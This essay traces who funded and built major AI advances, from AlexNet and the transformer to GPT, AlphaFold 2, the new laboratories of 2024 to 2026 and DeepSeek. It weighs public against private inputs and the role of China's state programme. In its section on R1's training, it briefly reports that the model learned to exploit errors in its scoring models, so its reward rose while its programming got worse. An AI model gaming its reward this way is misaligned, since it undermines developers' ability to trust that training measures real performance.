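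Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014, in work at the Université de Montréal for which Canadian public agencies and CIFAR provided money or computing. They added it to a network that worked through a sentence word by word. The Google team kept attention and dropped the rest of that network. Google's researchers also had public help with data. Their translation test came from an academic workshop that had received European Union research money, and part of their training text was proceedings of the European Parliament.

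Google had a commercial interest in better translation, but its managers did not plan the transformer. According to Steven Levy's history of the project in Wired (2024), the group formed informally around Jakob Uszkoreit's hunch that attention alone might be enough, and Noam Shazeer joined after overhearing colleagues discuss it in a corridor. Another member, Aidan Gomez, was an intern from the University of Toronto. The transformer counts as an incumbent's result because Google funded the work and employed the researchers, but their way of working was closer to the freedom of ARPA's early grants than to a corporate plan.

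Google researchers built BERT, a transformer for understanding text, in 2018, and the company added it to its search engine a year later. But all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2023, seven of them to found or co-found start-ups.

### OpenAI's GPT series, from 2018

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with pledges of $1 billion, of which it received only about $130 million. Ilya Sutskever was one of its founders. In June 2018 he and three colleagues, Alec Radford, Karthik Narasimhan and Tim Salimans, published the first GPT model.

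They trained a transformer in two stages. In the first, it predicted the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, with training adjusting the parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. This stage needs no labelled examples, because the text supplies the right answers. In the second stage, the team trained the model a little further on labelled examples of a particular task, such as answering questions. The model set new records on nine of the 12 tasks they tried.

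Others had already used this two-stage approach. Two Google researchers tried a version of it in 2015, and in January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published one that used an LSTM. OpenAI's team combined the approach with Google's transformer. The books came from a dataset that researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT had assembled. Training took eight graphics processors about a month, which a good university department could have afforded.

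A university department could not have built the next models. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists their sizes as 0.12 billion parameters for GPT-1, 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and about 175 billion for GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the usual formula its training compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly 4,000 times OpenAI's estimate for GPT-1, released two years earlier.

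OpenAI had a reason to expect this to work. Early in 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who was working with OpenAI, measured how a model's prediction error L changes with its number of parameters N. When data and compute were not the limit, they found

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

so ten times as many parameters cut the error by about 16%, and the next tenfold increase cut it by another 16%. The formula could not predict which abilities would appear at each size. But it meant that a company could estimate what it would gain by spending more, which DARPA's managers never could with machine vision. GPT-3 turned out to be able to do many new tasks after seeing only a few examples in its instructions, without the second stage of training.

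OpenAI could not easily raise enough money as a charity, so in 2019 it set up a profit-making arm. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later built a supercomputer for OpenAI. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, while OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credited hundreds of people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. By November 2026 OpenAI had reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

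### AlphaFold 2, 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Predicting the shape from its amino acid sequence had been an open problem for about half a century.

AlphaFold 2 uses evolutionary evidence about which amino acids touch in a folded protein. When one amino acid in a touching pair changes, the other often changes too, because the two still have to fit together. Comparing the same protein across many species can therefore show which parts of the chain are close to each other. AlphaFold 2 uses attention to pass information back and forth between a table of these related sequences and a table of every pair of amino acids in the chain. One step enforces the geometric rule that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A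 can't be far from C. The system then produces coordinates directly and refines them by feeding its output back in several times.

DeepMind, which built AlphaFold 2, was an independent start-up until Google bought it in 2014. The protein work began two years later, so AlphaFold 2 counts as the work of an incumbent. The main paper has 34 authors. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, much less computing than GPT-3 required. Supporting the laboratory was the larger private cost. DeepMind lost £477 million across all its projects in 2019, and its parent company covered the loss.

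The data DeepMind used came almost entirely from public science. Researchers who determine a protein's structure deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, where DeepMind could download it for free. The bank opened in 1971 with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020. American government agencies fund it along with partners in Europe and Asia. The bank's rough estimate is that an average structure costs $100,000 to determine, so redoing that work would cost about $17 billion.

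Some of those structures came from something like a national programme, of a kind that a history of AI breakthroughs would normally leave out. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health launched the Protein Structure Initiative to make the shapes of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars over 15 years, and its laboratories determined thousands of structures, although some biologists thought them poor value for money. The initiative did not reach its goal by its own methods, but its data helped AlphaFold 2 come close.

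The test was public too. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and invited anyone to predict them. The score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids in about the right place. On the hardest proteins, the winners' typical score was around 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

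University groups had worked out much of the evolutionary method, and some had already applied neural networks to it. After the 2018 contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, then at Harvard Medical School, criticised academic researchers for sharing too little and the big drug companies for doing hardly any research of this kind, despite their obvious interest in the answer. Being rich and established in the relevant industry was therefore not enough. After seeing DeepMind's presentation in late 2020, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built a system that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and published it in July 2021. A university's resources were nearly sufficient once the group knew that the problem could be solved and roughly how.

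### Ideas and scale

The GPT series has two rows because OpenAI changed so much between GPT-1 and GPT-4. The costs cover hardware or computing, except for GPT-4, where Altman did not say what the figure included.

| Advance | People | Type of organisation | Public inputs | Private inputs | Cost where known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 authors | University | Canadian research grants, CIFAR, a US grant to one of ImageNet's makers | Company grants for ImageNet, donations to CIFAR | About $1,000 for two graphics cards |
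| Transformer, 2017 | 8 authors | Incumbent | Canadian-funded work on attention, European translation data | Google's staff and chips | About $900 of computing |
| GPT-1, 2018 | 4 authors | Independent team (non-profit) | Book dataset from university researchers | Donations, Google's published design | Eight processors for a month |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Hundreds | Start-up with a large corporate partner | Little direct public money | Microsoft's investment and data centres | More than $100 million |
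| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 34 authors | Laboratory owned by an incumbent | Protein Data Bank, sequence databases, CASP | Google's money and chips | 128 chip cores for about 11 days |

In most of these cases, one kind of organisation made an idea work and another kind scaled it up. University researchers on public grants revived convolutional networks, and Google and Microsoft then built much larger ones. University researchers also developed attention, which Google scaled up. Google developed the transformer, and OpenAI, then a small non-profit, scaled it up. OpenAI both developed and scaled GPT, but only by changing from a donation-funded non-profit into a company backed by one of the world's richest firms.

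AlphaFold 2 fits this pattern poorly. DeepMind developed and trained it in one place, with a moderate amount of computing. The data had taken decades to scale up, and governments had paid for most of it. Li likewise collected the pictures for ImageNet before anyone had a method that could make full use of them.

New ideas also came from laboratories that were already large. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 models on people's judgements of which answers were better. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT used the same technique. OpenAI could hardly have discovered this without GPT-3, so the pattern of small teams coming first and large companies second is only a tendency.

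Liang and colleagues found the same shift from universities to companies in a broader sample of 173 well-known language and vision models. Around 2012 universities still produced most of the leading models, but in 2022 industry teams produced 25 and academic teams produced two. Academic papers also drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work, which would fit a division of labour where universities supply ideas and companies supply scale. But the study counts both Google and start-ups like OpenAI as industry, so it cannot show whether the universities' lost share went to incumbents or independent teams.

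### What four successes leave out

All four cases are here because they succeeded, so survivorship bias affects them too. Histories rarely cover small efforts that failed, such as a three-person university team whose network came ninth in 2012 or a corridor conversation at Google that led to nothing.

The absence of national programmes from the list is similarly weak evidence, because few governments were trying to build leading AI systems themselves between 2012 and 2020. The four cases also overlap a good deal. Three of the advances came from Google or from people who had worked there, and the fourth team joined Google within months. Sutskever worked on both AlexNet and GPT, and GPT and AlphaFold 2 both use ideas from the transformer. A single change, such as Hinton giving up on neural networks in 1995, could have altered all four.

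Later failures are easier to find because they involved more money. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, raised more than $1 billion to build its own frontier models, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff. Amazon did much the same that June with Adept, a start-up that two of the transformer's inventors had helped to found. Two months later Shazeer returned to Google from the start-up Character.AI in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. These companies had excellent researchers, and their investors did not necessarily lose money, but none of the three reached the frontier as an independent company.

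### New laboratories, 2024 to 2026

A fairer test is to take a group of new laboratories before anyone knows how they will turn out. By late 2026, six start-ups with famous founders had each raised about $1 billion or more, for a total of roughly $18 billion. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares their money, staff and computing power. FutureSearch judged a laboratory to be at the frontier if it had one of the top five models on a recognised index, or if independent experts credibly thought an unreleased model was that good. None of the six had met this standard.

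Three of them are the most relevant here, because FutureSearch expects them to get there first.

| Laboratory | Founded | Raised by late 2026 | Released by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $8 billion | Nothing |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | Beam 1.0, an open-weight model |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | More than $2 billion, with a larger round in preparation | Inkling, an open-weight model |

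Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build one product, a safe AI more capable than people, and to release nothing before it. The company raised $1 billion in 2024, $2 billion in 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. It has about 50 employees, so it has raised about $160 million per employee. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expected to have ten times as much computing power within a year.

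SSI is so secretive that it is almost impossible to assess. In August 2026 an investor said that it would launch a model within days. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated this, along with speculation that the model could keep learning after its training had ended, which would be a breakthrough in method. But by 26 November SSI had published no model, paper or demonstration (FutureSearch, 2026). It may have something remarkable that it hasn't released, but investors' claims are poor evidence of that, since investors gain if others believe them.

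Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-3, although only some of them are active for any one token. It ranked thirteenth of about 100 models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and FutureSearch put it roughly 20 points below the frontier. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available. It recommended the model as a base for customers to adapt.

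Inkling also relied partly on other laboratories' work. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's final training used data from existing open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, known as distillation, saves a newcomer a lot of time, but it is less clear that it helps the newcomer overtake the stronger model's developers.

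Murati's company announced a smaller successor in November 2026, 孙 (2026) reported in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*. The same month, Стаценко reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation and that a third of its team had left, some for Meta.

Reflection AI has taken nearly the opposite approach to SSI. It has about 230 employees and rents computers for $150 million a month. Its first model, Beam 1.0, appeared in October 2026 and scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the fifth-placed model scored 54.

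The remaining three started later and mostly have different aims. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known work on game-playing programs, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human data. LeCun's AMI Labs is betting that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 to automate scientific research, and it has since raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. A ranking of language models would probably leave out an early success at any of these companies, just as a 1987 ranking of expert systems would have left out neural networks.

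FutureSearch doubts that any of the six will catch up before OpenAI or Anthropic builds superintelligence. This is partly because it expects AI to soon speed up AI research, which would favour whoever is already ahead. Its dates are also uncertain. For SSI alone, its analyses give median dates of early 2029, June 2030 and April 2031 for a frontier model.

Two years is a short trial in any case, since OpenAI took four and a half years to get from its founding to GPT-3. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had models among the world's best by 2024, and in mid-2026 it and OpenAI held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index. So start-ups can reach the frontier, as DeepSeek also did with R1. But Anthropic was hardly small when it reached the frontier. It had billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, and soon afterwards it had thousands of employees.

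The latest start-ups depend on large companies from the beginning. Nvidia provided more than half of SSI's money, and *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that it might do the same in Murati's next round. Google has invested in both Ineffable and Discovery Loop, and a British government fund owns part of Ineffable. The founders may still choose their own research, and at SSI they evidently do. But Sutskever now needs a chip maker to agree that an idea is worth scaling up, unlike Krizhevsky, who could test one by buying two graphics cards.

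## DeepSeek and the Chinese state's AI programme

China allows a closer comparison than programmes from different countries and decades do, because a national AI programme and an independent team operated there at the same time. Both drew on the same universities and faced American limits on chip exports. The State Council issued its national AI plan in July 2017, and Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek six years later.

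### The 2017 plan and its corporate champions

The plan covered industry as well as research. In DigiChina's translation, it aimed for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. It also listed eight areas of basic theory, from big data to quantum computing, and eight of general technology, including natural language processing.

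Google's researchers had published the transformer only a month before the plan, which did not single out large language models. It did mention unsupervised learning and "deep intensive learning", presumably the translators' term for deep reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind R1. But the plan listed so many topics that almost any later advance would match one of them. This breadth avoided the risk Japan's planners had taken by relying entirely on logic programming, but it gave researchers little idea of what to do first.

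The plan also called for universities to set up AI institutes and degree courses, and to admit more master's and doctoral students. These measures may have mattered more than the plan's targets.

The Ministry of Science and Technology then chose corporate champions, often called the National AI Team (DigiChina, *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance*, 2019). In November 2017 it assigned self-driving vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech technology to iFlyTek. It added SenseTime for computer vision in 2018 and had 15 champions by August 2019.

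The companies benefited mainly from access to places to test vehicles for Baidu, public medical data for Tencent, and surveillance systems for SenseTime. In return, they had to open some of their tools and data to smaller firms and report to the ministry every year. DigiChina thought the companies would probably have built such platforms anyway.

The ministry was better at picking companies than at picking their fields. It assigned Alibaba to work on traffic and city services, but the company went on to build some of the world's most widely used open-weight language models.

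### The Beijing Academy of AI and Wu Dao

The state's most direct attempt at a breakthrough was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory that opened in November 2018 with backing from the science ministry and Beijing's city government. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) calls it China's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. According to VentureBeat, the Beijing government gave the academy 340 million yuan ($53.3 million) in 2018 and 2019.

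The Chinese government had usually funded research through grants from its national science foundation. The academy instead brought together professors from Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with leaders from Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. Ding and Xiao thought that this "big science" approach might suit large models, which cost too much for an ordinary grant.

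In mid-2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, which more than 100 scientists had worked on. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that it was the world's most sophisticated language model.

Ding and Xiao considered Wu Dao 2.0 overhyped. It was a series of separate models, including one for text and one for generating images, and no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter version. The parameter count was also less impressive than it looked. Many of the largest Chinese models of the time used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network processes each token, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation. Alibaba's M6-10T, which grew out of one of the Wu Dao 2.0 models, had 10 trillion parameters. According to Ding and Xiao, training it took 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than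 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Some teams also ran short of computing power. Huawei and its partners, including the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory, stopped training their model PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, whereas GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion.

The state laboratories had some successes. The Beijing academy or Peng Cheng Laboratory helped develop 11 of the 26 significant Chinese models that Ding and Xiao list from 2020 to 2022. One of the Wu Dao models beat the original GPT and Google's BERT on a range of language tests. The academy also released 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text, which other developers could use. But these models did not keep China near the frontier for long. *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead* (Gordon, 2025) reports that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, its Chinese rivals generally performed worse, even in Chinese.

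The academy was also embarrassed in 2022 when its 200-page review of research on large models, which had nearly 100 co-authors, was found to contain more than ten plagiarised sections. Ding and Xiao took this as a sign that the academy might struggle to coordinate so many people. That seems fair for the review, but the plagiarism is weak evidence of the quality of the models.

### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

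Liang had made his money at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded that used AI to trade shares. In 2021 High-Flyer built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, a year before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China.

An, Bi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* how they saved money on their computing cluster. They bought a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary servers, and wrote their own software to make up for the slower connections between chips. Each server had about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard system at 60% of the price. The cluster cost half as much as a standard one and used 40% less energy.

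They had designed it mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and added faster links between the chips when large language models arrived. DeepSeek's head start in computing was therefore partly luck, because High-Flyer had bought the right chips for a different purpose just before they became much harder to buy.

It was also expensive. High-Flyer put the cost at about 1 billion yuan, nearly three times what the Beijing government gave its academy in the academy's first two years. DeepSeek had a small staff, but it was not poorly funded compared with the state laboratories.

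DeepSeek had about 150 employees around the time it released R1. A ChinaTalk guest article by an MIT doctoral student contrasts it with the rest of China's technology industry, where 72-hour weeks and constant ranking of employees are common. At DeepSeek, groups formed around particular goals, and employees had no performance targets or weekly reports. The company paid more than ByteDance, hired many people straight from top universities, and allocated computing power by the quality of ideas rather than seniority.

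The ChinaTalk contributor thinks this is how DeepSeek beat richer Chinese rivals. The explanation is plausible and resembles accounts of the Google group that invented the transformer, but survivorship bias applies here too.

### How V3 used its computing power

DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a transformer with a mixture of experts. In most layers, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion work on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

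6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If all 671 billion parameters had worked on every token, training would have taken 18 times as much.

Spreading tokens evenly across the experts is difficult. The experts sit on different chips, so if the router sends most tokens to a few of them, the chips that hold the others are mostly idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse because it pushes tokens towards less suitable experts.

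DeepSeek found a neater solution. The router gives each expert i a score sᵢ for how well it suits the token, then picks the experts with the highest values of

sᵢ + bᵢ

where bᵢ is a correction. After each training step, the system lowers bᵢ slightly for any overloaded expert and raises it for any underused one. Suppose two experts score 0.60 and 0.58 and only one can take the token. If the first has been overloaded and its correction has fallen to −0.03, the second gets the token. The correction affects only the choice of experts. When the network combines their outputs, it weights them by the original scores.

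V3 also did much of its arithmetic with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which is faster and takes less memory but loses precision. DeepSeek reported that it was the first to show this working on such a large model. Another technique compressed the keys and values that a transformer stores as it generates text, which made the finished model cheaper to run.

DeepSeek took its basic ideas from earlier work. Google researchers, including Noam Shazeer, had made mixtures of experts work in large language networks by 2017, and China's state-backed laboratories used them in 2021. DeepSeek's contribution was to make many improvements work together at scale, on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules.

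### How R1 learned to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI showed with o1 that a model could do much better at mathematics and programming if it learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning from users and did not publish its training method, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made public a working method for training such models.

DeepSeek started from the base version of V3, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. It gave the model problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions with a known result and programming tasks with tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. DeepSeek gave a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, gave a separate reward for formatting the answer properly, and did not grade the reasoning.

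The training method then compared each attempt's reward rᵢ with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training made attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and attempts with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Ignoring the reward for layout, if four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an Aᵢ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason R1 depended heavily on V3.

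PPO, the standard alternative, uses a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek's method doesn't use a second network. In a test on a smaller model, a carefully tuned PPO nearly matched its accuracy, so the main advantages of DeepSeek's method were that it needed less computing power and less tuning.

The first result was a model called R1-Zero. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also got longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The word "wait" hardly appeared in its reasoning early in training but became common after about 8,000 steps.

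R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then more rounds of training that also covered writing and general questions. A program can't check answers to those, so DeepSeek trained other models to score them. With too much of this training, R1 learned to exploit errors in the scoring and got worse at programming while its reward went up. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too difficult to determine.

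Mu-ming Poo saw R1 as development "from 1 to 100", which is right in that OpenAI had built a reasoning model first. But OpenAI kept its method secret, so other developers could make little use of it. DeepSeek published a method that any laboratory with a strong base model could try, so R1 has a reasonable claim to be a breakthrough in method as well as in ability.

### What $5.6 million paid for

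Gordon reports that R1's release helped reduce the value of technology shares by more than $1 trillion, partly because DeepSeek had said that V3's final training run cost less than $6 million. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "a joke of a budget". DeepSeek published the R1 figures later.

| Stage | Hours of H800 chip time | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
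| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to V3's widely cited $5.576 million, and the other three add up to R1's $294,000. R1 started from the V3 base model, so its figure only makes sense when added to V3's.

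The $2 is an assumed rental price, so these figures estimate what the computing would have cost to rent. The V3 report says its figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and the R1 figure omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Neither includes salaries or the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $61 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

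The figure seems credible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million hours of chip time, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 was efficient, but its cost still fit the known relationship between a model's size and its cost.

Many people wrongly compared the $5.6 million, which covers one training run, with the total budgets of American laboratories. Even Sam Altman's figure of more than $100 million for GPT-4 is a poor comparison, because OpenAI had trained that model more than two years earlier. DeepSeek's total resources were much larger. ChinaTalk quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, citing an estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Amodei thought that some of them had probably been smuggled, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work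 complied with the export rules. Amodei runs a competitor and supports the export controls, so he is not a neutral source, but even half that number of chips would be far more than most start-ups could afford.

### Did the state help?

A ChinaTalk contributor argues that DeepSeek was neither a state-led project nor a direct beneficiary of Chinese AI policy. High-Flyer funded all of its research, and the company took no money from the state or large technology firms, so it was free of the priorities and management habits that come with such funding. On this reading, DeepSeek is an outlier and proves little about China's system of innovation.

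In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Scanlon (2025) disagrees and calls DeepSeek's success the product of "a deeply embedded state-backed innovation strategy". Scanlon points out that by December 2023 DeepSeek had become a "national high-tech enterprise", a status that brings lower taxes and access to subsidies and research grants. At least 17 provinces, including DeepSeek's home province of Zhejiang, promised AI companies vouchers for computing. The state also gave large AI grants to Zhejiang University, where Liang had studied.

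The dates help to separate support that could have contributed to V3 and R1 from support that arrived too late.

| Event | Date | Could it have helped V3 and R1? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liang studies at Zhejiang University | 2000s | Yes, but it came before the 2017 plan |
| Universities start AI degrees under the plan | From 2019 | Yes, through recent graduates |
| High-tech enterprise status | By December 2023 | Yes, slightly |
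| Liang meets Premier Li Qiang | 20 January 2025 | No, R1 came out the same day |
| Bank of China promises 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry | January 2025 | No, three days after R1 |
| Liang attends a meeting with President Xi Jinping | February 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek's first outside investment | June 2026 | No |

Scanlon appears to be mistaken in dating the meeting with Li to early 2024, a date that would mean the government had noticed DeepSeek long before its breakthrough. Chinese state television showed Liang at the meeting on 20 January 2025, and ChinaTalk's article from early 2025 also describes it as recent.

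The high-tech status did come first, but it was probably worth little. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have it, and it cuts the tax on profits from 25% to 15%, which does not help a research company that has no profits. Scanlon gives no evidence that DeepSeek received any particular grant or used a computing voucher. The vouchers were worth up to about $300,000 per company, or about 5% of V3's nominal cost, and were meant for rented computing, whereas DeepSeek had its own cluster.

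The case that the state helped through education is much stronger. DeepSeek hired young people from Chinese universities, nearly all of which are public. China's first undergraduate courses in AI began in 2019, so their first students graduated in 2023, just as DeepSeek started hiring. It is unclear how many of them DeepSeek recruited, and the best computer science departments were strong well before 2017. ChinaTalk's contributor says that DeepSeek used only local talent, whereas Gordon mentions some engineers trained in the West. But even by Gordon's account, public universities supplied most of DeepSeek's staff.

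The state also influenced DeepSeek by accident, through financial regulation that was not part of any AI plan. Both authors say that High-Flyer moved into AI research after regulators cracked down on speculative trading in 2021. The crackdown can't fully explain the move, because An and colleagues mention a cluster that High-Flyer used before building its larger one that year. But it may still have made trading less attractive and research more so.

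ChinaTalk's contributor is therefore more accurate about who chose DeepSeek's direction and who paid for it. Scanlon is right that DeepSeek benefited from public support, but the most important support was education, and a general education system is a weak argument for naming corporate champions.

### Z.ai and Moonshot

Two of DeepSeek's competitors had closer connections to the state projects. Tsinghua University describes Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, as its spin-off. Zhipu worked with the Beijing academy in connection with Wu Dao. One of the Wu Dao models of March 2021 was called GLM. Tsinghua, the academy and Zhipu developed a much larger version together in 2022, and Z.ai still uses the GLM name for its models. Z.ai's investors include a fund backed by the Beijing government, as well as Tencent and Alibaba, two of the original champions.

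Moonshot looks more like DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua and in the United States, founded it in 2023 with private money, and Alibaba became a major investor. But Yang had earlier co-founded Recurrent AI, which worked with Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory on PanGu-α. Japan's Fifth Generation project had its most lasting effect through the people who worked on it, and something similar seems to be true of PanGu-α.

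R1 was also less of a one-off than it seemed. On the day DeepSeek released it, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, trained with a similar kind of reinforcement learning, and said it matched o1 on mathematics. The method might have become public within days even without DeepSeek. R1 got nearly all the attention, perhaps because DeepSeek let people download it.

Investors did not obviously prefer the independent companies. In June 2026 the stock market valued Zhipu at $95 billion, while private investors valued DeepSeek at about $59 billion and Moonshot at $30 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). These valuations reflect expected profits far more than scientific originality. Still, Zhipu grew out of a state-backed project and had become the most valuable of the three, which does not fit the idea that state connections ruin a laboratory.

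### The distillation dispute

American officials offer another explanation for China's progress, which is that Chinese companies distil American models. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

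In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

DeepSeek said in its R1 paper that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. It admitted that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This is DeepSeek's own account, and it covers only the base model.

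Distillation clearly works. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its own models, and this greatly improved their reasoning. But distillation doesn't explain R1-Zero well, because that model improved by attempting problems and having its answers checked. OpenAI had also hidden o1's full reasoning, so there was less to copy. The accusation may matter more for later models. If it is true of them, American companies paid for part of what looks like independent Chinese progress, much as Moonshot's models contributed to Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling.

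### State money after success

Officials embraced DeepSeek quickly once R1 was famous. Gordon writes that after the meeting with Xi in February 2025, Chinese telecoms companies promoted DeepSeek's models, then technology and consumer companies adopted them, and finally local officials did. The state was now helping DeepSeek find users, which is different from helping it make discoveries.

DeepSeek kept refusing outside investment for more than a year. It began accepting it in 2026 to pay for computing power and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan, or just over $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that Liang put in 20 billion yuan, with Tencent considering about 10 billion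 and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. That would leave at most 15 billion for everyone else, including any state funds.

Jiang adds that people had expected China's state fund for the chip industry to lead the round, and that Liang contributed a large sum to keep control of the company's direction. DeepSeek never announced the deal, so the details come from unnamed sources and a few stock exchange filings. One filing, from a luggage maker with a tiny indirect stake, implied that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan, while Jiang's source said 400 billion.

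The next round was twice as large. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reported in October that the target had risen from 50 billion to about 100 billion yuan, and that DeepSeek was building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion that month, more than 2,500 times the nominal computing cost of V3 and R1 together. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* says that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

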